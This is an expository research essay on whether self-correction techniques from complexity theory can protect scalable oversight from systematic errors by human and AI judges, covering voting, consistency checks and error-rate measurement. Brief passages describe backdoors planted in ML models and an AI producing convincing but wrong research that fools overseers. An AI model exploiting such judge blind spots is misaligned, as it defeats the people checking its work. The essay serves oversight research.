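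Bogdanov and Trevisan extend the result to non-adaptive self-correctors. With these, the share of satisfiable queries can depend on x, so nobody can supply it in advance. To estimate it, the verifier picks one of the self-corrector's queries and hides it at a random place in a long list of random formulas. The verifier knows roughly how many random formulas are satisfiable, so the prover can tell only a few lies without being caught. It can't aim those lies at the hidden query because it can't tell which formula that is.

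This works only if the self-corrector doesn't strongly favour particular queries. Suppose it makes q queries and tolerates an error rate of δ. Call a query heavy if the self-corrector is more than q/δ times as likely to make it as a uniformly random draw would be to pick it. At most a share δ of all inputs can be heavy, because the self-corrector makes only q queries. The verifier can therefore answer "no" to every heavy query without asking the prover. This causes errors on at most a share δ of inputs, which the self-corrector tolerates. Most of the remaining work is getting the prover to show which queries are heavy.

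The theorem holds for any μ that a fast program can sample from, and also for very low error rates. Even if a program for SAT were wrong on only one in n¹⁰ formulas, no non-adaptive polynomial-time procedure could correct it on every formula, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem rules out adaptive reductions in general. In an adaptive reduction, one lie can change all the later queries in a run, which may produce extra satisfiable formulas that hide further lies. Feigenbaum and Fortnow calculate that the number of runs a prover can newly spoil roughly doubles with each round. If the number of rounds grows no faster than log n, the verifier can make up for this with more runs and the hierarchy still collapses, but the argument fails if the number of rounds grows faster.

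Feigenbaum and colleagues give some reason to take this gap seriously. They show that, under a plausible assumption about very long computations, even NP contains sets with an adaptive reduction but no non-adaptive one. The best-known reductions for lattice problems are also adaptive, but they start from approximate versions of these problems in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates, so those versions are unlikely to be NP-complete.

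A reduction can also use the fact that the average-case solver is itself an efficient program, which a reduction that must work for arbitrary oracles can't do. Shuichi Hirahara used this fact to prove that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every one of them has an algorithm that takes about 2 to the power n/log n steps in the worst case, somewhat better than exponential. Nobody has yet shown that the same assumption would give these problems polynomial-time algorithms. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether it would is equivalent to a question about estimating how far a string can be compressed. The paper also shows that standard arguments, the kind that still work when every program gets access to the same oracle, can't settle the question.

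### Finding reductions automatically

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined random self-reducibility in 1984, and for four decades experts had to find each reduction by hand. In *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2026), Erata, Paradise and colleagues built Bitween, a system that searches for these reductions. It runs a program on random x and r and on combinations such as x + r, x − r and x·r. It then uses regression to look for a simple equation relating the outputs, rounds the coefficients to fractions, and checks the result with computer algebra.

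They tested it on 80 functions, including exponential and trigonometric functions and functions used in machine learning. Bitween found reductions for 43 of them, among them the first known one for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

When a language model could propose other kinds of query, the number rose to 64. For f(x) = e^(x²), for instance, it found that f(x)·f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). It also found reductions for all 17 functions in another test on objects such as matrices and quaternions. Every version of the system had difficulty with inverse trigonometric and logarithmic functions. The search covered only equations of low degree, so failing to find a reduction doesn't prove that none exists.

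These numbers probably overstate how many of the functions have a working self-corrector. The test functions take real numbers, and the researchers sampled inputs between −10 and 10. If r is uniform on that range, x + r is not, so the queries are only roughly random. Some of the equations also hide very little about x. For softmax, which here takes two numbers, one listed equation is f(x + r, y + r) = f(x, y). The difference x − y is the same in every query, so a program that always fails at that difference would fail on every query.

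### When errors fall in random places

Nareddy and Mishra (2025), in *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers*, avoid the negative theorems by changing the assumption about errors. In their random-noise model, the program errs on a random set of inputs, though its wrong answers can be anything. A recovery reduction then has to work on every input, for all but a tiny share of the possible sets of errors. They found such reductions for SAT and many other NP-complete problems, including graph colouring, finding a large clique, and finding a route that visits every point once. These reductions are deterministic and non-adaptive, and they tolerate error rates of almost 1/2.

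The method relies on symmetry. *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains it for cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Renaming the points doesn't change whether the network has a clique of a given size, so the corrector gets answers for many renamed copies and takes the majority. A very symmetric network has few distinct copies. If every point is connected to every other, for example, all the copies are identical. But the symmetry also leaves so few sets of points to check that the corrector can compute the answer directly.

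This fails if someone can choose which inputs the program gets wrong. A network of 20 points has at most 20! renamed copies, fewer than one in 10³⁸ of all networks of that size, so an adversary could make the program wrong on every copy and barely change its error rate. Ordinary bugs could have the same effect, because a program that mishandles a certain shape of network will probably mishandle it under any names. Even in the random-noise model the errors are systematic, so the corrector has to use equivalent questions rather than repeat the same one.

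### Structure and difficulty

Whether a function has a useful random self-reduction depends on its structure and has little to do with how hard it is to compute. The permanent is at least as hard as SAT, since computing it lets you count a formula's solutions and so tell whether there are any, but the permanent has a non-adaptive random self-reduction and SAT probably doesn't. EXPTIME-complete problems have one too, although they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Feigenbaum and colleagues show that for any countable class of functions, some function outside the class has a non-adaptive random self-reduction. Since the computable functions form a countable class, some uncomputable functions have one.

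Easy functions satisfy the formal definition trivially, because φ can compute f(x) itself and ignore the queries. Such a reduction is useless for correcting a program, and many easy functions have no better one. An example is the function that is 1 if all n input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. As with Mori and Itoh's function, random queries hit the input that matters, here the all-1s input, too rarely to help.

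Different methods also rely on different structure in the problem. Nareddy and Mishra note that renaming points works for cliques but not for multiplying whole numbers. If the two numbers are large primes, the only equivalent question is the same pair in reverse order. With an error rate of 49%, at least one of the two answers is wrong about 74% of the time. But multiplication modulo R can be corrected by splitting each number at random, because multiplication distributes over addition.

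## Whether questions for human judges can be randomized in the same way

A corrector for human judges would have to randomize questions the way the linear corrector randomizes numbers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AISI post that models the judge as an oracle, likewise concludes that getting around a systematic error requires asking different questions. It is hard to find different questions whose answers settle the original one. Three judgments make useful test cases: whether a step of a proof is valid, whether a summary is faithful to the study it summarises, and whether a plan, such as one for introducing a new insecticide, is acceptable.

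### Taking the conditions in turn

A corrector needs both the program and the right answer to stay the same while it works. Human judges remember earlier questions, and one who has just rejected a plan may be harsher on the next. Developers can mostly avoid this by giving each question to a new judge, so the need for a consistent judge adds expense but isn't a serious obstacle. The question also has to include any circumstances that affect the right answer. A proof step's validity doesn't depend on the date, but a plan may be acceptable in one country and not in another.

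The question also needs to have a right answer. Proof steps nearly always have one and summaries usually do, but it's easy to overestimate how clear the answer is. The research organisation Ought (2020) asked experts to write claims about film reviews, and the experts had to be at least 90% sure whether each claim was true or false. Judges later rejected 12 of the true claims, and Ought decided that the truth of five of these had been ambiguous all along. People with different values may disagree about a plan even when they know all the facts.

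The right answers must also belong to a known family whose members differ widely from each other, which is a problem for all three judgments. Suppose two standards for plans agree except that one accepts plans with a well-hidden conflict of interest. If one plan in a thousand has such a conflict, the standards differ on 0.1% of plans. We then can't determine which standard is right just from knowing that a judge is wrong on at most 1% of plans. This problem never arises for the linear corrector, because two different linear functions on bit strings differ on half of all inputs.

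The corrector also needs random questions. Adding a random r to a number gives another number, but nobody knows how to add a random summary to a summary, and a uniformly random string of letters is nearly always gibberish. The distribution μ therefore has to cover only meaningful questions, which makes shifting harder. This problem arises even for lists of numbers in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which uses self-correction to protect machine learning models against backdoors, hidden misbehaviours that an attacker plants on chosen inputs. If the inputs fill only a bounded region, subtracting a random point u from the input x can land outside the region, where the model's accuracy is not guaranteed. The paper avoids this by picking two points on a straight line through x so that each point alone is uniformly distributed over the region. There is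 no known equivalent of a straight line for summaries.

Finally, the corrector needs a rule for deriving the original answer from the others. Knowing that twenty other proof steps are valid doesn't show whether this one is. When the other questions do bear on the original, their answers are usually evidence rather than terms in an equation that can be solved for the original answer, and the pieces of evidence overlap. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing oversight methods that split a fuzzy task into easier subtasks may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

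### Asking about random variants

The closest equivalent is to ask human judges many versions of a question with the details changed. Paul Christiano suggested this in 2016 to protect human judgment from questions designed to exploit it. Chen and colleagues mention rephrasing questions and taking majority votes as ways to make conclusions less sensitive to a few wrong human answers.

An AI system's report might contain this inference: "Exposed colonies survived as well as unexposed ones, with no significant difference, so the insecticide is safe for bees." We could write twenty variants by changing the numbers, the insecticide, or the order of the sentences, or by replacing the bees and insecticide with salmon and a new feed. Judges might wrongly accept the original for either of two reasons.

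The first possible source of error is the wording. Judges may read "no significant difference" as proof that the two groups were the same, when the study was too small to detect one. If sixteen of the twenty variants describe the result in plainer words, and judges get those right, the majority verdict will be right. The variants then work much like the random shift, because most of them avoid the input on which the judge fails.

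The other possible reason is that the judges have a mistaken intuition about comparisons. In the honeybee report, they missed that beekeepers had moved their weakest colonies away from the sprayed fields. Every variant has to keep this flaw, because without it the inference might be sound and we would learn nothing about the original from the answer. So the judges accept all twenty variants, and their unanimous verdict is wrong. Linear functions don't have this problem, because x + r on its own contains no information about x.

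It also takes judgment to know which details are safe to change. Swapping bees for salmon is harmless only if nothing in the inference depends on how bees behave. For a linear function, we know exactly how f(x + r) relates to f(x), but here we'd have to ask someone whether the change is safe, and that person might make the same mistake.

The variants' share of μ matters more than their number. Ten details with five options each give almost ten million versions of the question, but if those versions have total probability p under μ, and the judge's overall error rate is at most ε, the error rate among them can still be as high as ε/p. To guarantee that the judge is right on most of them, p has to be more than 2ε. With an error rate of 1%, the variants of this one inference would have to make up more than 2% of all the questions judges see.

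Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about randomized smoothing, which queries a model at many points near the input and combines the answers. Smoothing can work well against small disturbances to the input, but an attacker who controls the model can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues' own method spreads its queries out like ordinary data, so an attacker can't corrupt most of the answers without making the model visibly worse.

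Their example of a tax authority that screens filings with a model from an outside company shows both kinds of failure. In one version of the attack, a small change in how an address is written makes the model pass a fraudulent filing. Rewriting the address at random would probably prevent this. In another version, the model passes every filing from a secret list of favoured people, and rewriting the filing doesn't help as long as the person stays the same.

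Stubborn mistaken intuitions like these do seem to be common in people. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes three experiments in which people rated political arguments. According to the article, their prior beliefs about the topic affected the ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the arguments did. The researchers suspected that asking people for their beliefs first had made those beliefs seem relevant, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The result was the same. This changed the order of the questions rather than their wording, so it doesn't directly test random variants. But a bias that comes from what people think about the topic would presumably survive any rewording that kept the topic.

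### Showing each judge only a small piece

Christiano's other candidate, meta-execution, splits a question up instead of varying it. Each judge sees a short message containing text and pointers to other messages. The judge can open a pointer, send a question to another judge, or reply. A judge checking an argument might see only "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", where each bracket stands for a message the judge hasn't opened. If judges go badly wrong whenever they read a certain phrase, the hope is that no judge will read the whole phrase, because a different judge handles each word and others work only with the pointers.

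Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives an argument for why the pieces should be safer than the whole. It measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so that rare questions count as complex. The μ used here is unusual. Half of the time it produces a question by taking another random question and picking one of its subquestions. A subquestion such as "when did [a] happen?" comes up in checking whether [a] caused the Great Depression, whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and so on. Suppose a judge splits every question into 16 subquestions. If more than 32 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, that subquestion is more common under μ than any one of them, and so less complex. Splitting again and again should then lead to questions so simple that judges answer them safely.

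This resembles a weaker form of random self-reduction, because a subquestion only has to lose about five bits of information about the question it came from. But a common question can still be in the bad set. If the error rate is at most 1%, only questions with more than 1% of the probability each are certain to be outside that set, and there can be at most 99 of them. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition of complexity and expects that a better one exists.

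Some abilities are also lost when a task is split among judges. A person who has learned French from examples can translate a sentence but can't break that skill into steps. If no judge may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the judges can use only simple methods like looking words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes that the remaining simple abilities are enough to rebuild the others. Splitting can also produce a bad result even when each judge answers correctly. For example, if one judge works out what the user wants and another works out which behaviour would best achieve it, together they may produce a ruthless plan that neither would endorse.

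Christiano later added a note to the original proposal that meta-execution can't work on its own, though the basic approach still seemed plausible.

Ought tested a simpler kind of splitting with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, backed by subclaims and quotations, and a different expert added quotations that pointed the other way. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and a claim counted as true only if the judges accepted every step. The task is close to checking whether a summary is faithful. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

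When people saw only the claims, they guessed correctly on 20 of 51. With the split arguments, the procedure was right on 69% of claims, but only with cut-offs that Ought chose afterwards to suit the data. Two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. A version that showed quotations for the main claim, without any subclaims, reached 65%, and the experiment was too small to show whether adding subclaims helped.

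Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the characters were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", and the judges believed the claim. Someone who read the whole review would have known that the characters were older, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation made that clear. For eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing, which is particularly hard to spot from a fragment.

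### The algebraic shortcut

A standard method gives any set of yes-or-no answers the structure that self-correction needs. Chen and colleagues point out that any database of 0s and 1s can be extended to a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. If we extended the judge's answers this way, the polynomial corrector might seem able to fix the wrong ones.

A small example shows why it doesn't. Suppose plans differ in only two respects. Let z₁ be 1 if a specialist has reviewed the plan and 0 otherwise, and let z₂ be 1 if the plan uses insecticide. A plan is unacceptable only if it uses insecticide and no specialist has reviewed it. The polynomial that matches all four right answers is

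g(z₁, z₂) = 1 − z₂ + z₁z₂.

It equals 0 when z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, and it equals 1 for the other three plans. Modulo 101, it also has a value at every other pair of numbers. At (5, 7), for example, it is 1 − 7 + 35 = 29.

The corrector needs values at random points like this one, but no judge can supply them, because a plan is either reviewed or not and can't have a 5 in that place. Chen and colleagues' protocols for low-degree oracles assume that the oracle answers at any field point. This is reasonable for a database, because a computer that holds all of it can compute the value.

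Extending a judge's answers to field points would require collecting every answer first. The value at a field point is a weighted sum over the whole table, and changing any one entry changes the value at nearly every point, so no entry can be left out. Even with 100-bit questions, about a dozen characters of text, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. The reductions for PSPACE-complete functions avoid collecting the table only because those functions are powerful enough to compute the sum. There is no reason to think that a person's answer to an ordinary question contains a weighted sum of their answers to all the others.

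Even the complete table wouldn't help, because the polynomial copies the table's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts unreviewed plans that use insecticide. All four answers are then 1, and the polynomial that matches them is the constant 1. Because this is a valid low-degree polynomial, the corrector has nothing to repair and returns 1 for the plan that the judge got wrong. That single mistake also makes the polynomial differ from the right one at 98% of the 10,201 field points.

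We could instead ask only about real plans, where every variable is 0 or 1, but the tolerable error rate for degree d is then just under 1/2ᵈ⁺¹. The polynomial for an arbitrary table of n-bit questions can have degree n, and the table has 2ⁿ entries, so the limit can be less than half an entry, which means even one wrong answer is too many. Correction is possible only if the right answers already have low degree, and the extension can't lower their degree.

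### Judgments with usable structure

As with programs, the structure has to be in the right answers rather than in the judge. Goldwasser and colleagues stress this for machine learning models, where the attacker may choose the model but not the truth it is supposed to predict. They also show that if the right answers follow no pattern, querying the model is no better than collecting the same number of correct examples, because knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another.

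An arithmetic answer can be worked out from the answers to other questions. Suppose people keep getting 47 + 38 wrong. We can pick a random number, such as 29, and ask for 47 + 29, which is 76, and 38 − 29, which is 9. We then ask for 76 + 9, which is 85. Goldwasser and colleagues use this method for a program that is wrong on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. All three answers are then right about 61% of the time, so the majority answer over many trials is reliable. The method would still fail with a judge who got every sum involving 47 wrong, because every trial includes one.

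Some formal steps can be checked with arithmetic. A judge may be convinced that (a + b)² = a² + b², but with a = 3 and b = 4 the two sides are 49 and 25. Two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so testing a few random values will catch nearly any false identity, and no one has to judge the identity itself. This doesn't extend to logic in general. Deciding whether one logical formula follows from another is as hard to self-correct as satisfiability, so it probably has no non-adaptive corrector. If a proof is written out in full, though, a computer can check every step without a judge.

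Some judgments about code can be corrected, but as with other judgments, these tend to be the ones a computer could make anyway. If a program computes a numerical function with a random self-reduction, its outputs can be tested and corrected. The system that Erata and colleagues built needed only 15 random samples to find the reduction for the sigmoid function. But most software does things like taking bookings, and judging whether it does them the way the customer wanted is much like judging whether a plan is acceptable.

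Two results come closer to ordinary judgment, but both have demanding conditions. Suppose judges score plans, and the right score is a weighted sum of ten measurements such as cost and expected bee deaths. The straight-line method of Goldwasser and colleagues would estimate a plan's score by extrapolating from judges' scores for other plans. Extrapolation magnifies small errors, so their theorem guarantees an estimate within 10 points of the right score only if judges are within 0.05 points on most plans.

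Suppose instead that a plan is acceptable if it passes a short checklist, but we don't know which of its many yes-or-no features are on the list. Another of their methods uses the untrusted answers to find the features that matter, then estimates their weights from a limited number of trusted answers. For a checklist of three items, the proof covers judges who are wrong on at most about one plan in 2,300. The method also requires judges to evaluate random combinations of features, some of which are contradictory, such as using no insecticide and spraying it only at night.

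Nobody has found a structure like this for faithful summaries or acceptable plans in general. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families of functions common in real data would allow self-correction.

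## Measuring a judge's error rate without an answer key

A corrector is only guaranteed to work if the error rate is below some threshold, such as 1/4 for a linear function. So someone has to measure the error rate first, which is difficult without an answer key. Rubinfeld and colleagues solved this for linear functions with a test that needs almost no right answers.

### Testing a linear program

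The test, usually called the Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld linearity test, repeats three steps:

1. Pick x and y uniformly at random.
2. Run P on x, y and x + y.
3. Count a failure if P(x) + P(y) differs from P(x + y).

Each of the three inputs is uniformly random, so a program that differs from a linear function on a share ε of inputs fails at most 3ε of the trials. The reverse, that a program which rarely fails must be close to a linear function, is harder to prove. O'Donnell proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) that if a function from bit strings to a single bit fails a share δ of trials, it differs from some linear function on at most a share δ of inputs. So if 3% of trials fail, the program differs from the nearest linear function on between 1% and 3% of inputs.

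For other linear functions, *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* gives a limit of 2δ, provided that δ is below 1/16. The proof defines g(x) as the value the self-corrector would return for x, which is the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y. The trials form a table with a row for every x, a column for every y, and a mark in each cell where the trial fails. A share δ of the cells is marked, so at most 2δ of the rows can have marks in half or more of their cells. In the remaining rows, P(x) equals P(x + y) − P(y) for most y, so P(x) = g(x). P and g therefore differ on at most 2δ of inputs, and a second counting argument shows that g is exactly linear.

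A program that fails more often can be far from linear. In an example by Don Coppersmith, P returns 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. With arithmetic modulo 81, a trial fails only when x and y leave the same nonzero remainder, so P passes seven trials in nine. But the closest linear function, which is 0 everywhere, disagrees with P on two thirds of inputs.

The test also doesn't identify which linear function P is close to. A program that multiplies by 36 modulo 101, when it should multiply by 37, passes every trial although it is wrong on every input except 0. An additional check that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 37 catches this error on the first trial. The check uses outside knowledge about f, but it needs relatively few trials because a program close to the wrong linear function fails nearly every time. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong verdict, Warmbrand's tester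 for modular multiplication runs about 9,600 trials of the linearity test but only 266 of the additional check.

### Consistency checks on judges

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies the same idea to systems whose answers are hard to verify. The tester finds a relation that the right answers to several questions must satisfy, and checks whether the given answers do. For example, a claim and its negation can't both be true, and a conclusion that follows from its steps must be true if all the steps are. If the answers break such a relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if we can't tell which.

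Consistency checks put a lower limit on a judge's error rate. If each check involves k questions and the judge fails a share δ of the checks, at least δ/k of the answers are wrong. For instance, a judge who accepts both a claim and its negation in 10% of pairs must be wrong on at least 5% of the questions.

A corrector needs an upper limit on the judge's error rate, and these checks don't provide one, because even a judge who gets every question wrong never accepts both a claim and its negation. In the honeybee report, a judge who overlooks that beekeepers moved their weakest colonies will accept the inference, accept the conclusion that the insecticide is safe, and reject the claim that it is unsafe. These answers are consistent with each other.

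Researchers met the same problem when they tried to find out what language models represent as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) searched a model's internal activity for a feature that takes opposite values on the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, as truth does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) then proved that any yes-or-no property of questions can meet this condition perfectly. For example, a feature could mark "yes" as true when the question mentions bees and "no" as true when it doesn't. In experiments, the method sometimes found features other than knowledge. As with the linearity test, some further check has to pick out the intended answer, but nobody has an equivalent of P(z + 1) = P(z) + 37 for truth in general.

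Consistency checks are still good at exposing bad judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare six candidate answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct contradicted itself 76% of the time when the order changed, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 25% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

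People did no better, contradicting themselves on about a third of pairs. On complex tasks, an average of 6.5 of their 30 answers per question would have had to change for the answers to fit any ranking of the six candidates. If a true ranking exists, with ties allowed, more than a fifth of the 30 answers must have been wrong on average.

Feng and colleagues found that, across thirteen AI judges, consistency correlated strongly with accuracy on tests that have human-labelled answers (coefficients from 0.79 to 0.89). Consistency may therefore help developers choose between judges, even though it can't show that a particular judge is accurate.

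Asking the same question again is a much weaker check. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 texts three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of texts, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, at 0.275 and 0.340, though the raters agreed closely with each other. Llama, the more consistent model, was less accurate, and its scores were on average 23 points too high on a 100-point scale.

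### How many judgments to check

To get an upper limit on the error rate, we have to compare some of the judge's answers with correct ones. Suppose we draw n questions at random from μ and find no errors. If the error rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5%, we can rule out an error rate of ε or more with 95% confidence. This takes about 3/ε questions, or 299 for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

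The sample has to be larger if errors turn up. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 473 questions if one answer is wrong and 628 if two are. Even a good judge will often need a larger sample, because one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake.

Without a corrector, the error rate has to be far lower than 1%. If the steps are independent draws from μ, ε must be below about 0.013% for a 400-step report to have a 95% chance of containing no step from the bad set. Certifying that would take about 23,000 checked judgments.

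These figures assume that we check the judge's usual answer, which means asking several people each question. If we check only one answer per question, the bad set may be up to twice as large as the limit suggests. With two possible answers, a judge may be right up to half the time on questions in the bad set, so a single check can miss the error.

The limit also holds only for the distribution we sampled and under the same conditions. Roger Dearnaley pointed out in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. An error limit measured on rested judges reading ordinary reports therefore doesn't apply to judges reading arguments written to fool them.

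### What experts get wrong

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets for measuring how well people and AI systems detect flawed reasoning. The datasets contain long solutions to hard problems in fields such as medicine, science, programming, and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded what was wrong. Some flaws are a model's own mistakes. A model inserted the others on purpose, and experts often made them subtler.

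An extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports how often experts' verdicts differed from the answer key and how often experts who were shown a flawed solution identified the flaw listed in the key.

| What the experts judged | Wrong verdicts | Flaw correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program solves a competition problem | 1.6% | not measured |
| Whether an argument about such a program is right | 7.8% | 60% |
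| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 7.7% | 87% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 8.9% | 85% |
| Sentences in arguments about law | 10.5% | 59% |
| A model's answers to hard medical questions | 42.3% | 34% |

Even the result for programs, by far the best, doesn't show that the error rate is below 1%. It comes from 633 judgments, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 2.6%.

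The medical error rate is high partly because the researchers chose questions that the model, a version of GPT-4, mostly got wrong, instead of sampling ordinary questions at random. The medical task also differs from the others in other ways. The clinician accepted 92% of the sound answers but caught only 44% of the flawed ones. Overall, the clinician was right 58% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right 72% of the time.

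Experts were worse at identifying flaws than at giving verdicts. The gap was more than 30 percentage points for law and for arguments about programs, but about 6 points for Lojban and surgery. Two experts may describe the same flaw differently, so some of the gap may not reflect real mistakes. The gap still matters for methods like debate, in which the judge may have to rule on one particular flaw.

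The answer keys are also imperfect. Two clinicians separately answered each of the 319 medical questions, using the internet if they wished, and on 97 questions neither gave the answer in the key. Both clinicians may have been wrong, the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. The researchers excluded these questions. In the law, Lojban and surgery data, experts disagreed on 890 of 4,843 sentences, and the scoring excludes those too. The hardest questions were probably the most likely to be excluded. For surgery, where experts disagreed on 20% of sentences, the error rate on all sentences could be between about 7% and 27%.

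Building such a key is also slow. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. At that rate, one clinician would need about 145 hours to check 300 judgments and about 1,450 hours to check 3,000.

### When nobody has the right answers

UK AISI wants its assumption about the judge's error rate to be verifiable by experiment. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, objected in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that this seems impossible, because we don't know the right answers to many of the questions we would want to ask the judge. Irving gave two replies.

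His first was that we can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and more time. If we also know such a team's error rate, μ, we can bound the judge's error rate, ε, by comparing their answers. Suppose the two disagree on 5% of questions and the team is wrong on 2%. The judge's error rate must then be between 3% and 7%. But measuring the team's 2% raises Dai's objection again. If the team and the judge make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, however often they are wrong.

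A better-resourced judge can be hard to find. In the medical data, two clinicians with plenty of time couldn't settle 97 of the questions. On the rest, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did far better than a clinician at telling sound answers from flawed ones. It scored 0.94 against 0.55 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. We could use a model like that as the better-resourced judge, but we would be trusting the kind of system the judge is supposed to oversee.

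Irving's first reply is strongest when the extra money pays for a different kind of evidence. For the programming problems, the researchers ran each corrupted program on test cases to confirm that it had a bug, so the answer key didn't depend only on people reading the code. For the insecticide, a controlled field trial could show whether the judges were right to accept the report's conclusion. Such checks measure the judges' error rate on questions that someone can test. Applying that rate to questions that nobody can test requires a further assumption, and judges may well do worse on those.

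Irving's second reply is to treat ε, the share of wrong answers the oversight procedure is designed to withstand, as a setting. Developers would raise it until the AI system started to fail at the work they wanted, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

This gives as much protection as developers can get while keeping the system useful, but it doesn't measure the judge's error rate. If the system stops being useful at 2% and the judge is wrong on 3% of questions, the developers will choose a setting below 2%, and the guarantee won't apply. The procedure gives them no way to detect this. They also have to decide whether the system is still useful, and a system that produces convincing but wrong research might seem very useful.

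The replies help more in combination. If a comparison with better-resourced judges puts the error rate between 3% and 7%, and the system still works well at a setting of 8%, the setting covers the whole range. If the system stops working at 2%, the developers at least know that they can't rely on the guarantee.

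## Which errors repetition, voting and training remove

Once developers have some idea of how often their judges are wrong, they can try to reduce the errors by collecting more judgments. They can put each question to several judges and take a vote, or train an AI system on many judgments. Both methods cancel out random errors. Voting never removes systematic errors, but training sometimes does.

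### The arithmetic of voting

If nine judges are each wrong on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least five err, which happens about 0.09% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general rule in 1785. As *When the crowd gets it wrong* states it, if judges vote independently and each has the same probability, above 1/2, of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

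Now suppose that all nine judges get the same 10% of questions wrong and the rest right. Each judge is still wrong 10% of the time, but now the majority is too, and adding more judges who make the same mistakes would not help.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each judge is wrong 80% of the time on a difficult 5% of questions and 6% of the time on the rest. A single judge errs on 9.7% of questions, and a majority of nine errs on 4.9%. Adding more judges leaves the figure at about 5%, because extra votes on the difficult questions only make the wrong verdict more likely.

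*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. Let S be everything the judges share, including the question, and let p(S) be the probability that a judge is right given S. If the judges' votes are independent given S, then as the number of judges grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below 1/2. When there are two possible answers and S is just the question, this limit is the probability of drawing a question from the bad set. Voting therefore removes the judges' errors on questions outside the bad set, but none of their errors on questions inside it.

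Researchers often describe overlapping errors by an effective number of votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of judges and γ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand judges are worth about ten independent ones. This number measures how much the vote share varies by chance, not whether the majority is right. If most judges are right on each question, even a highly correlated panel approaches certainty as it grows, just more slowly.

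### How much judges' errors overlap

Voting helps with some human judgments. *Making better decisions in groups* describes studies of cancer diagnosis in which the majority verdict of independent dermatologists was more accurate than the verdict of the best single dermatologist.

For another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Kohli (2026) estimated in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The estimate comes from datasets in which 100 people labelled each question. It is probably too high, because the right answer was defined as the majority answer of those same people, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

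AI judges' errors overlap more. Kohli's nine models from seven developers, judging the same questions, were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. In one dataset, a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap.

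Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 AI judges were worth only about two votes by the same measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 votes, and differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not remove the shared errors. Choosing judges for their differences helps a little. When Li and colleagues replaced one or two strong members of small panels with less accurate models that made different mistakes, the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

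### Judges who have read the same answer

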